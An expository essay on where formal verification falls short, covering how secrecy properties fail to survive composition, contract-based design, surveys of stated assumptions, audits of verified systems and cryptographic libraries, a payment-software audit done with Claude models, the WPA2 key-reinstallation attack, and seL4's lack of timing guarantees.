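Some properties can hold for every component of a system but not for the whole, even when the interfaces match perfectly. The classic example, from the computer security researcher Daryl McCullough, concerns secrecy. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, describes it in detail. In the report, a system is secure if someone who sees only its public events can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

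System A receives secret inputs and produces secret outputs at arbitrary times. At some point it publicly outputs "stop", followed by "odd" or "even", depending on whether the total number of secret inputs and outputs so far is odd or even. An observer learns nothing about the inputs from this, because A may have produced an odd or an even number of secret outputs. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it.

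When the two systems are connected, each one's secret outputs become inputs to the other, and A's "stop" goes to B. Both systems count every secret message that passes between them. Without secret inputs from outside, their counts are equal, so they both output "odd" or both output "even". If one outputs "odd" and the other "even", the observer knows that a secret input came from outside, so the combined system is insecure even though each part is secure. This leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues point out that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one.

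*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) proposed a stricter property called restrictiveness, which a combined system does have if each of its components has it. It requires that a secret input never change anything in the system's state that could affect its later public behaviour. System B is not restrictive, because a secret input just before "stop" changes whether it outputs "odd" or "even".

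Abadi and Lamport's theorem doesn't help with secrecy. McLean explains in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* that their theory deals with properties that are true or false of a single run, while secrecy depends on which other runs are possible. Removing some of a system's runs can't make it unsafe, but it can break secrecy. Suppose engineers build a version of A that never produces secret outputs. The description of A allows every run of this version, yet "odd" now reveals that there has been an odd number of secret inputs.

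This also limits what can be proved with a conformant model, because such a model may allow behaviour that the real system does not have. The extra behaviour is harmless when checking whether two cars collide, but it can hide a real leak when checking whether a secret leaks.

Feedback causes many of these failures. According to McLean, secrecy properties of this type generally still hold when one system feeds its output into the next, but not when the second system also feeds output back to the first. Zakinthinos and Lee proved that a related property, noninterference, still holds when systems are composed without feedback, and found a particular way of connecting systems that preserves it with feedback.

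### Different logics, clocks and probabilities

Two teams may also write their proofs in different logics. Goguen (2006), in *Theorem Proving and Algebra*, notes that there are many logical systems and names "institutions" as a general framework for them. An institution describes a logic's language, its models and when a sentence is true of a model, so that researchers can prove that a translation between two logics preserves truth. Somebody still has to write that proof for the logics in question, and small differences in convention can matter. In Lean's main mathematics library, for example, any number divided by zero is zero. If a car has no brakes, so that its deceleration *b* is 0, its braking distance *v*²/(2*b*) is zero, and any positive gap exceeds it. In a logic that leaves division by zero undefined, proving that the gap exceeds the braking distance includes proving that *b* is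 not zero.

Proofs that represent time differently can be just as misleading when combined. Suppose the perception team proves that its unit marks every obstacle within 60 m in every image, and the controller now brakes at the first mark. The controller's proof treats time as continuous, but the camera takes only ten images a second. An obstacle that comes within 60 m just after one image is only 58 m away in the next, and on the wet road the car hits it at 4 m/s.

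Lamport describes a similar problem with a digital clock. If its hour and minute displays don't change at exactly the same time, the clock briefly shows 8:00 or 9:59 as it changes from 8:59 to 9:00. A model that updates both displays in one step doesn't contain these states. Likewise, if a perception unit updates the gap and the speed one after the other, the controller could combine a new gap with an old speed.

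Probabilities are hard to combine because each depends on the conditions in which it was measured. Suppose the perception unit detects 99.9% of obstacles in time, and the controller always stops the car after a timely detection. If the 99.9% figure applies to the obstacles this car will meet, the car fails to stop for at most one in 1,000. But the figure may describe images instead of obstacles, or a test set recorded mostly by day. It is also an average over the speeds in the tests, while the controller's proof covers every speed up to 20 m/s. If the car usually drives at the speed where the perception unit performs worst, the average overstates how often the unit will detect obstacles in time.

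If two sensors fail independently and each misses one obstacle in 1,000, adding the second, such as a radar, reduces the risk of a miss to one in a million. But if heavy rain causes all the failures of both, the combined system may still miss one in 1,000. Independence is a further claim about the world, and neither sensor's miss rate is evidence for it.

### Components without a specification

For some learned components, nobody knows how to write the guarantee. No formula describes which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so "the unit detects every pedestrian within 60 m" can't be stated as a condition on its images. Researchers can instead state and prove that small changes to an image don't change the network's answer. But a network also has this property if it misses a pedestrian in the original image and in every slightly changed version.

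What counts as correct also depends on the task. In an example from Wing, a network that looks for cars on the road should recognise a dented car as a car, while one that does quality control in a car factory should treat the dent as important. Wing suggests writing the verification task as D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data, including data the network hasn't yet seen. This requires a reason to trust D, so Wing suggests either checking D separately with statistical tools or starting with a description simple enough for people to inspect, then refining it. Wing also asks which properties of an AI system can be proved part by part and which belong only to the whole, but leaves the question open.

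A network that chooses the car's speed is easier to check than a perception network. A monitor can check each choice of speed against a formula from the safety proof, but the car has no record of the true gap to compare with the perception network's output. A second sensor helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first one's.

### Why conformant models do combine

Reachset conformance, unlike secrecy, still holds when components are combined. Lützow and colleagues proved this for components connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, and for any system built from these three arrangements. If each component's model contains everything the component can do, the connected models contain everything the system can do.

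This approach would have revealed the mismatch between 50 m and 60 m. The braking model would take as input every detection distance that the perception model allows, rather than an assumed distance. If any of those distances led to a crash, the combined reachable set would overlap the unsafe set.

The theorem requires each model to be conformant for every starting state and input that its component can have in the assembled system, because the proof passes all of one component's possible outputs to the next. A brake model that is conformant only for constant pressure doesn't qualify if the driver may pump the pedal. The connections also need models, since a cable can delay or distort a signal. These models needn't be exact, as long as they include every distortion that can occur.

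Feedback must be strictly causal, meaning a component's input at one time step may depend only on outputs from earlier steps. The proof then works by induction over time steps. If the model contains all outputs so far, it contains the next input, and therefore the next output. Without this delay, each output would depend on an input that depended on that same output, and the induction would fail. Abadi and Lamport's circular argument needs a delay for the same reason.

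The combined set must also account for how the real system can change from one moment to the next. In the earlier pendulum example, the model allowed the angles *a* and −*a* at each of two moments, but not a swing from one to the other. If the next component measures the change in angle, that change is always zero in the model but can be 2*a* in the real pendulum. The proof by Lützow and colleagues avoids this error by combining any value at one moment with any value at the next. This keeps the result sound but makes the sets larger.

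### Combining coverage

The theorem presupposes full conformance, which measurements can't establish. What engineers can get from measurements is a bound on expected coverage, and Lützow and colleagues show that these bounds combine too. If engineers fit *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_N parameters for *N* components, with *n* test cases for each component, then for the whole system

expected coverage ≥ 1 − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_N)/(*n* + 1).

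The system can leave the combined model only if at least one component leaves its own model, so the probability that the system does so is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual components. This bound holds whether or not the components fail independently.

Fitting all the parameters at once to *n* tests of the assembled system would give the same bound. The bound gets weaker as the number of components grows. A single component with three parameters and 299 test cases has an expected coverage of at least 99%. For a system of ten such components, the bound is 90%, and raising it to 99% would take 2,999 test cases for each component.

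The test cases for each component must also be exchangeable with the cases it will encounter in the complete system. Otherwise, a component could perform well in testing and then receive different inputs from its neighbours. Engineers can meet this condition by using the recorded output of one component as the test input for the next. This removes part of the advantage of working separately, because each team has to know what signals the other teams' components will send.

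The remaining advantage can be large. If a system has five components and each comes in four variants, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 complete systems to analyse, but only 20 component variants.

### The composed brake model

Lützow and colleagues tried this on their brake test bench. They split the brake into a hydraulic unit, which turns the commanded pressure into actual pressure, and a friction part, which turns pressure into braking torque. They treated the hydraulic unit as a black box, as engineers often must with a supplier's product. They trained a small neural network to predict its pressure and fitted uncertainty bounds to the pressure in all eight runs, T1 to T8. They fitted the friction model separately to the torque in the same runs.

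When the researchers connected the two models, the combined model predicted torque directly from the commanded pressure, and its reachable sets enclosed the measurements without further fitting. The connection was exact because both models used the same quantity, the pressure reading from the test bench. If the friction model had used the true pressure instead, the researchers would have had to allow for sensor error when connecting the models.

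The combined model predicted a wider range of torques than the friction model on its own, which starts from measured pressures. Its range was also wider than that of the researchers' earlier model of the whole brake, which used physical knowledge of the hydraulics and set all its bounds together. Models fitted separately must each allow for their own worst case, even if the two worst cases never occur together.

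The experiment illustrates the theorem but is weak evidence about future stops. The researchers used all eight runs for fitting. The two models have 21 uncertainty bounds between them, so with eight test cases the coverage formula gives 1 − 21/9, which is negative. Guaranteeing 90% coverage would take at least 209 cases, even without counting the network's weights, which the researchers trained on the same runs.

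The two parts were also connected in series, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the sets would grow in a feedback loop between components. The theorem guarantees that the combined set is large enough, but not that it is small enough to be useful. In a loop the sets could grow exponentially, as the computed range did for the steering controller, and a safety proof based on them would then fail.

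### Contracts

Engineers usually address mismatched interfaces with contract-based design. They write a contract for each component, preferably before anyone builds it, consisting of an assumption about the component's surroundings and a guarantee. They check that the contracts fit together, and each supplier then has to show only that its own component fulfils its contract.

The perception unit's contract might assume visibility of at least 200 m and a speed of at most 20 m/s. It might guarantee that the unit has marked an obstacle in five consecutive images by the time the obstacle is 60 m from the front bumper. To write this down, the teams must settle what "clear conditions" and "detected" mean.

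Contracts also provide a test for replacement parts. A new component can replace an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A camera that detects obstacles at 70 m, but only in daylight, fails this test if the old one also worked at night.

Lamport was sceptical of such methods. He argued that splitting a proof into components usually adds work, because somebody has to invent the assumptions. He accepted that splitting is unavoidable for a component meant for several systems. But he doubted that this would become a practical concern within 15 years, since engineers in 1997 rarely reasoned formally about even one system.

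A contract covers only what its writers thought to include. The contract for a digital circuit refers to inputs of 0 and 1, but Abadi and Lamport note that a real wire can carry a voltage in between, which may make the circuit behave bizarrely. Similarly, hard braking tilts a car's nose and camera down. If neither the brake contract nor the camera contract mentions the tilt, the two may be fully compatible even though the obstacle leaves the camera's view as soon as the car brakes.

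The replacement test is also unreliable for secrecy. The version of system A that never produces secret outputs would pass because it does nothing the original description forbids, but it still leaks. McLean found that secrecy properties generally don't hold after this kind of substitution. For a learned perception unit, the guarantee may be a percentage measured on test data, which the controller's proof can't treat as if it were always true.

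Finally, some assumptions remain even when all the contracts fit together. No other component guarantees 200 m of visibility, so it becomes an assumption of the whole car. Someone then has to make sure that the car drives only in such conditions, or add a sensor, with its own contract, that measures visibility and slows the car down in fog.

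## Surveys and audits of verified systems

Engineers can test an assumption, such as 200 m of visibility, only if somebody has written it down. To find out which assumptions researchers state, Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime monitoring. They recorded 321 guarantees and the 423 assumptions these depended on, leaving out conditions too vague to be false, such as that the environment "behaves reasonably".

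### What published guarantees assume

Li and colleagues gave every assumption one or more of 14 labels and sorted the labels into four categories. The last column shows how the categories apply to a car.

| Category | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The braking equation describes the real brakes |
| External constraints | 19.0% | The car in front doesn't reverse |
| Physical | 18.7% | The brakes take hold within 0.5 s |
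| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | The camera detects every obstacle within 60 m |

The most common label, at 35.5%, covers assumptions about the model's mathematical form, such as that its equations are smooth. Another 14.3% of the labels concern whether the model fits the real system under the stated conditions, which would include an assumption of reachset conformance.

Assumptions about sensing and perception account for only 8.5%, although a car can't brake for an obstacle it doesn't detect. They were less common behind safety guarantees than behind guarantees about performance or the existence of a valid plan. Li and colleagues conclude that many papers take accurate sensing for granted. They cite one exception, which proves safety if at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements are missing, a condition that anyone with the sensor's log could check.

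Assumptions about neural networks were also rare, and most of them limited how sharply a network's output may change with its input. Most papers treated a network like any other function in the model, which makes it hard to tell whether the network is responsible when a guarantee fails.

Papers often state the initial states they assume, but readers can easily overlook how much depends on them. The stopping rule for the car assumes that the obstacle appears at least 35 m ahead when the car is travelling at 20 m/s, so its guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs out 15 m ahead. Many of the published safety and robustness guarantees also hold only from certain initial states. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the set of initial states and how the guarantee changes with it.

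They also found that papers often express uncertainty through fixed bounds, which don't show how probable a violation is. They suggest stating two probabilities:

Pr_D[Pr_Ω[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α] ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the collection of the data, and Ω is the system's later operation. With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of the data sets that engineers might have collected would give a guarantee holding on at least 99.9% of journeys. This is more informative than a bound on expected coverage because it also limits the risk of an unlucky data set.

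The percentages are rough. Li and colleagues warn that they may have counted some assumptions about sensing and neural networks under their broad label for the form of the model. Page limits may also have led researchers to leave out assumptions they had checked. The survey covers only what people write in papers, so somebody has to examine working systems to find out which assumptions fail in practice.

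### The verification boundary

Verified programs usually contain some unverified code, because they need a network, a disk or an operating system, and few projects prove all of that correct. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) uses the term "verification boundary" for the interface between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without proofs. A guarantee's trusted base includes any unverified code that the guarantee depends on.

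*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) shows how developers can distinguish what they have proved from what readers must trust. The theorems establish that the code computes what the formalised standards require and never aborts with an error. Readers have to trust that the top-level theorems express the right requirements, that other programs call the code correctly, and that the compiler and computer behave as expected. They don't have to trust the intermediate lemmas, because the proof checker checks them. The programmers tried to prevent secrets from leaking through the program's timing, but the paper states that they did not prove they had succeeded.

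### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to cooperate even if some crash or the network loses messages. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep identical copies of a service on several servers. Chapar stores data on several servers and should never show a user an update without the earlier updates it depends on.

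The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and specifications, simulating network and disk faults, and looking for bugs they knew from other systems. They found 16 bugs.

| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 |

The shim layer is the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Nine of its eleven bugs could make servers crash or hang.

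The proof for Chapar assumes a reliable network, but Chapar's shim layer sent updates over UDP, which can lose or repeat packets. In one test, a client stored "NA" under a key and then replaced it with "Request". A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply" under another key. When the network repeated the packet containing "NA", the server applied it again, and a third client read "Reply" under the second key but "NA" under the first. The proof rules out this kind of result only if the network doesn't repeat packets.

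Verdi could lose data in a crash because it cleared its old backup before it had safely written the new one. Another bug crashed Verdi when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory. A tool had generated the function's code from verified source, but the proof of its correctness didn't consider memory use.

IronFleet's servers recognise repeated requests and carry them out only once, but the specification doesn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that, under the specification, a single operation on a counter could leave it at any value. The developers confirmed that the requirement was missing but did not consider this a bug, since they had a different understanding of the property they had proved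 and had known about the omission. A proof can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns what users need.

Chapar's specification error made an assertion vacuous. The assertion was meant to check that a photo was available whenever the post announcing it was visible, but because of a wrong variable name, it checked the post again and always succeeded.

The most alarming tool bug was in the program that ran IronFleet's verifier. If the underlying prover crashed, this program missed the error message and reported success, even for code that asserted "false". IronFleet's download package also contained incompatible libraries that made the prover crash, so a developer could have seen a report of success when nothing had been proved.

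Fonseca and colleagues looked for errors in the verified protocols and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of 555 confirmed bugs, only 12 (about 2%) were in the protocols, but each system had at least one, which suggests that verification prevents errors that experienced programmers still make. About 70% of the bugs were in storage and management tools, which the three verified systems largely lacked, so verifying the protocol removes some difficult bugs but leaves most of the kinds that users report.

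The researchers attribute the difference to redundancy. A verified protocol is wrong only if the programmers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or tools hides it. In the shim layer, a single mistake is enough to cause a bug. They therefore built a set of tests for the verification boundary, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Two cryptographic libraries

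Cryptographic code is a popular subject for verification because the algorithms have precise public standards and small errors can be disastrous. The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a partly verified library, and hpke-rs, which encrypts messages. *Fast, constant-time, correct* (Bernstein, 2025) quotes an advertisement that called libcrux formally verified and promised the highest assurance that it was "safe to use and free of bugs".

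Kobeissi reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Nine are in unverified code, including a byte-order error that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

Another of the nine was a counter in hpke-rs that silently returned to zero after 2³² operations, or about 50 days at 1,000 operations a second. The encryption needs a different number for each message, and with some common ciphers, reusing a number lets an attacker read or forge messages. RustSec's advisory (2026) rates the bug as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

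Two more bugs were in the code that checks digital signatures under the ML-DSA standard. In the standard's smallest version, a valid signature contains only numbers below 130,994. Numbers in a signature can go up to 131,072, but libcrux rejected only those of 262,066 or more, so its check never rejected anything. *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026), published by Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, reports that a malicious signer could have produced signatures that libcrux accepted and other software rejected. Cryspen's build settings listed 27 ML-DSA modules as verified, but not the top-level code for signing and checking signatures.

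The other four faults were in specifications or proofs. Three of them concern ML-KEM, a standard that lets two parties agree on a secret key. ML-KEM compresses some numbers to *d* bits. To restore a number *y*, a program multiplies it by 3,329/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. In whole-number arithmetic, it can do this by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder:

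(3,329*y* + 2ᵈ⁻¹)/2ᵈ.

For decompression, the formal specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. Adding 1,664 is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. For *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the specification gave 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) states that the result was wrong for every input at all five values of *d* in use. This is slightly exaggerated, because at *d* = 11 the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs.

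The specification of ML-KEM encryption also left out a step that converts a polynomial back to its ordinary form before adding it to others. A lemma in a proof about reading stored data stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in one bit. The fourth fault was in ML-DSA, where the definition of *x* times *y* multiplied *x* by itself instead.

None of these four faults was in the code that users run. The program restored compressed numbers correctly and included the missing conversion. Other tests also suggest that the ML-KEM code was sound. bshastry, who runs automated comparisons of ML-KEM implementations, reports no discrepancies in about 10 million runs involving libcrux.

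A proof that code matches its specification should fail when the two disagree, but in these cases nobody had run the relevant proofs in full. F*, the proof language used for libcrux, lets developers "admit" a module, accepting its claims without checking them. The standard build settings admitted modules that were slow to verify, and Symbolic Software found no automatic job that turned on full checking. Yet Cryspen's documentation listed the module with the one-bit claim as fully verified.

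Full checking would not have exposed the faulty multiplication, because the prover had no access to its definition and relied on unproved axioms about multiplication. Symbolic Software argues that this makes all proofs based on the axioms worthless. That may go too far. By its own account, the axioms describe correct multiplication, so proofs that use only the axioms could still reach correct conclusions. But the axioms contradict the definition, so giving the prover access to the definition might make it possible to prove anything.

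### The maintainers' account

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, gave the company's view in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (12 February 2026). He helped to develop HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. HACL* consists of about 245,000 lines of verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified C. A tool generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly from the verified source.

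The HACL* developers twice found errors in the specifications during the library's nine years of use, and had to change both the code and the proofs. Users more commonly found bugs in the unverified C, for example in how it handled byte order on unusual computers. Most bugs in the distributed systems were also outside the verified code. The HACL* evidence comes from a summary by Bhargavan, a maintainer, rather than an audit, and it doesn't list the individual bugs.

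Bhargavan acknowledged two recent bugs in libcrux, both in unverified code. One was in a replacement for an instruction that some Arm processors lack. According to GitLab's advisory *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), this bug led to wrong hashes, wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Bhargavan had written the faulty code and tested only on newer processors, which never ran it. Bhargavan added that so far "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

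Symbolic Software replied the same day by publishing the three ML-KEM faults. The ML-DSA findings came later in February, so Bhargavan's statement doesn't cover them. Whether the statement was wrong depends on what counts as verified code. The faults were not in code whose proofs had passed a full check, so they don't refute the statement if only such code counts as verified. But a user who relied on Cryspen's documentation would have counted the module with the one-bit claim as verified.

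The two sides also describe the checking process differently. Bhargavan wrote that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. Both descriptions can be accurate if the automatic checks run on every change but admit the slow modules without proof.

Later replies were more conciliatory about the bugs in running code. Cryspen fixed the two signature-checking errors on 4 March and credited the discoverer. A security notice for hpke-rs, in GCVE's database entry *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf*, credits Kobeissi with reporting the counter bug. The flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which strongly supports Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". Both companies sell services in this field and have an interest in how customers see the dispute, but anyone can check the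 formulas and build settings in the public code.

In April, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examined hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into F* for verification. It presents five pieces of deliberately flawed cryptographic code that compile, pass functional tests and go through the translation without a warning. In some of them, the translated program behaves differently from the original, so a proof about the translation doesn't apply to the program that runs. The examples show that such errors are possible but don't show that libcrux contains them.

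Kobeissi also compared Cryspen's libraries with Amazon's partly verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both, but the developers dealt with them differently. According to Red Sky Alliance's summary of the comparison, *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, Amazon states that its proofs cover only part of the library, reruns them whenever the code changes, and keeps machine-readable records of what they cover. A clear boundary shows users where they still need tests, though it doesn't make the unverified code safer.

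### A proof with the wrong security property

*Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl, 2025) describes a case in which errors in specifications and proofs made the running code behave wrongly, which did not happen in the audits of IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar and libcrux. A zero-knowledge protocol is meant to let someone prove a statement, for example that they know a password, without revealing anything beyond the truth of the statement. It should also be sound, meaning that nobody can convince an honest verifier of a false statement.

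Researchers had implemented a zero-knowledge protocol in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, and generated a program from it. They stated that the program was sound and revealed nothing about the secret. Oechsner and colleagues found that an error in the soundness proof allowed an attack that made honest verifiers accept false statements. They also found that a verifier could recover the secret, because the formal definition of "reveals nothing", which the developers had taken from earlier work, was inadequate for protocols of this type.

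The program therefore met neither central guarantee, even though a computer had checked the proofs. Pereira had worked on the original implementation, so part of this audit was a developer re-examining earlier work. The faults were in what the formal statements meant, so testing the verification boundary would not have revealed them. Defining a security property can be harder than describing the program. The requirement that a store must not lose data is easy to state, but a definition of secrecy has to cover everything an attacker might learn.

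### Specifications that are simpler than the code

A formal specification can also diverge from a program that was not written to be proved correct. Ouyang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification*, studied ZooKeeper, which many companies use to coordinate their servers. They had previously written its official specification in TLA+, a language for describing how systems change from one state to the next. When they compared that specification with the code, they found three kinds of gap.

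Specifications commonly assume that an operation is atomic, meaning that it happens in a single step. When a ZooKeeper server starts following a new leader, it has to record the leader's number, store missing transactions and send a confirmation. The specification treats this as one step, but the program does it in several, so the server can crash after recording the number but before storing the transactions. The specification doesn't include that state, so a model checker can't find a bug that depends on it.

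The other gaps concern concurrency and missing transitions. One part of the program hands transactions to another part that stores them later, while the specification stores them immediately. The program also sends some confirmations that the specification omits. Each simplification can exclude states that the program reaches, so the specification is not an over-approximation.

A more detailed specification would cover these states but take even longer to check. The model checker TLC could not finish checking the official specification in ten days, even for three servers, three transactions and a few crashes and network failures. Ouyang and colleagues therefore wrote detailed and simple specifications of each part of ZooKeeper. To check one part, they combined its detailed specification with simple ones for the other parts, which omitted none of the actions visible to that part. They also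 compared the specifications with the running code to look for remaining differences.

This method revealed six serious bugs, and ZooKeeper's developers adopted the fixes. The researchers also looked at TLA+ specifications for five other systems, including MongoDB and etcd, and found that these often left out concurrency within a single computer. That suggests the gap is common, although they didn't test whether it hides bugs in those systems.

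### Code as its own specification

If specifications fall behind the code, one remedy is to derive them from it. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, tried this on the payment software of Dubray's own restaurant, which has to keep the till, the card terminal and the payment company's server in agreement. The till can't communicate with the terminal directly, so it polls the server every two seconds for updates.

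Claude language models wrote the software, and Claude models also audited it. They built a formal description from the code, noting which lines each transition came from, and used TLC to check every state. As long as certain additional failures did not occur, the description satisfied the safety properties, including that every successful charge is either recorded or recoverable. The audit found seven gaps in how the software handled failures.

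In the most serious gap, an employee cancels a payment while the till is still requesting it. There is nothing to cancel yet, so the request goes through and the customer can still pay. The till shows the payment as cancelled and keeps no record that would help find the charge. In two test runs of another gap, the software accepted $16.80 for orders of $21.80 and marked them as paid.

For these tests Dubray used an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's server. Dubray then sent a repeated payment request to the company's sandbox, a test version of the real service. The sandbox returned the existing payment's number in a different part of the message from where the software looked for it. The software's procedure for recovering from repeated requests could therefore never run with the real service. One of the seven gaps lay inside that procedure, so that gap could not occur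 either.

The audit missed this because the emulator contained the same misunderstanding as the software. Dubray calls the emulator a "correlated oracle", where an oracle is whatever decides which test results are correct. De Millo and colleagues had raised the same problem about programs and specifications that aren't derived independently of each other. The sandbox test is also limited because it used a payment without a physical card and the live service may differ from the sandbox.

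Dubray also asked seven language models to derive specifications from the payment code and tested the specifications against 101 recorded steps. Claude Fable 5's specifications reproduced every step in all 15 attempts, whether written in JavaScript or TLA+. But the recordings came from runs with the emulator, so a perfect score means the specification matches the code, including any mistake the code and emulator share. Deriving a specification from code can show that the code breaks a stated rule, such as never losing a charge, but not that the programmers misunderstood an outside service.

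A requirement may also be missing from the code altogether. An early version of the repair issued refunds automatically. Dubray, as the restaurant's owner, rejected it because it would in effect have let every employee issue refunds. The formal description did not specify who was allowed to issue them.

### What audits cannot show

These audits don't provide a rate of faults per verified system. The researchers didn't choose systems at random, and several had a personal connection to what they examined. The counts also mix very different things. Fonseca and colleagues' 16 bugs include one that the developers don't regard as a bug, and Kobeissi's 13 vulnerabilities include both a critical encryption error and a wrong constant that never affected the program. The total of 16 in Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) covers six projects.

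The number of bugs also depends on how much a system does. Verdi had the most bugs of the three distributed systems, but it was also the only one that saved its data to disk to recover after a crash. Three of its bugs were in disk operations, and a system without this feature couldn't have had them. Even when an audit finds no bugs, the system may still have some that the auditors didn't think to look for.

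Comparing verified systems with unverified software is even harder. Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare bug totals between the two. The unverified systems in their study were much larger, had far more users and came from large teams. Users reported the bugs in those systems over one year, while the researchers themselves searched the verified prototypes for bugs.

Running the same tests on different programs gives a fairer comparison. Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yang and colleagues, who tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in the verified compiler CompCert. That is well below the average per compiler, but the compilers differ in size and features, and the number of bugs found also depends on how long people test each one. In a later comparison by Symbolic Software (2026), libcrux, a library with formal proofs, passed 54 of 78 ML-KEM tests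 and failed none, with the other 24 skipped. Kyber-K2SO, a library without such proofs, had the same result, so these tests couldn't distinguish between them.

None of these studies was a fair trial, which would give two teams the same requirements and budget. One team would write proofs, and the other would spend the same effort on testing and review. A third team would then search both systems for bugs without knowing which one had proofs.

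## Cases in which a verified system met conditions its model omitted

Most of the faults auditors found were in unverified code or mistaken formulas. But even if the formulas are right and the code follows them, the real system can get into a state the model does not contain. Researchers have described such gaps for Wi-Fi encryption, an operating-system kernel, neural networks, an aircraft warning system and a distance rule for self-driving cars.

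### Wi-Fi keys installed twice

The WPA2 protocol encrypts traffic on Wi-Fi networks. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router, called the "four-way handshake". Both sides derive a fresh key from a shared secret, such as the Wi-Fi password, and then install the key, meaning they start encrypting with it. In 2005, researchers published proof sketches that the handshake provides authentication and keeps the keys secret.

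In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 without guessing the password. WPA2 combines each key with a counter, whose values must never repeat while the key is in use. The standard lets the router resend a handshake message in case the first copy was lost. A laptop that received the message twice would reinstall the same key and reset the counter to its starting value. An attacker could cause this by interfering with the exchange, and then decrypt traffic. The attack didn't require learning the key, so a theorem about the key's secrecy doesn't exclude it.

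*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) lists three simplifications in the 2005 model, any one of which would have hidden the attack. The model left out properties of the encryption, such as what happens when a counter value repeats. It included only one of the protocol's counters, which was said to always increase, though on some devices that follow the standard it does not. It also treated each exchange as a fixed sequence of messages, without the transitions that reset counters. The model therefore could not reach a state in which the same key is in use with its counter back at the start.

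Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures in 2017 and argued informally that they would work. The IEEE, which publishes the standard, adopted a slightly different countermeasure. In 2018 the two researchers found new variants of the attack that bypassed both their own countermeasures and the IEEE's. Some of the variants used a power-saving mode that had seemed irrelevant to security.

Cremers and colleagues then built a model that includes resent messages, key renewals, the counters and the power-saving mode. They analysed it with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of protocols, which assumes that the attacker controls the whole network. They also assumed, pessimistically, that the attacker learns a key as soon as a counter value repeats under it. Without countermeasures, the model reproduced the attacks. Cremers and colleagues then added two of the proposed countermeasures. A device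 must not reset the counter of a key already in use, and it must delete the key for group messages before going to sleep. With these in place, they proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. The proof has about 70 lemmas, and Tamarin proved all but three of them without manual help.

Cremers and colleagues state that their model leaves out side channels and mistakes in individual devices, among other things. For example, a flaw called Kr00k made some Wi-Fi chips keep transmitting after a device had disconnected. The standard doesn't allow this, so a proof about the standard can't reveal it.

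Protocol models also commonly treat the shared secret as impossible to guess, although many people choose weak passwords. Cremers and colleagues mention that WPA2's design inherently allows password guessing. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026) reports that researchers added guessable secrets to an existing WPA2 model that could already reproduce the key-reinstallation attacks. The analysis then also found a password attack called PMKID, which was missing from the original results.

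WPA3, the successor to WPA2, came out in 2018. *What a Mesh* (2026) presents the first formal verification of the WPA3 handshake, using one model of the communication between devices and another of the devices themselves. The analysis revealed previously unknown vulnerabilities in the WPA3 specification, so any device that followed the specification correctly would have them.

### A kernel proof without time

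The developers of the seL4 kernel proved that its binary code meets its specification and that the kernel can keep programs from passing information to each other without permission. The confidentiality proof covers storage channels, in which one program leaves information where another can read it, but not timing channels, in which a program learns something from how long an operation takes. According to *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), the approach behind the seL4 proofs "has no concept of time".

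Timing channels arise because processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories. If two programs share a cache, one program's activity affects which data stay in it and therefore how fast the other runs. The official description of a processor's instructions largely omits caches, because they affect the speed of a calculation but not its result. A model based on that description has no variable for the cache's contents, so it can't represent this kind of leak.

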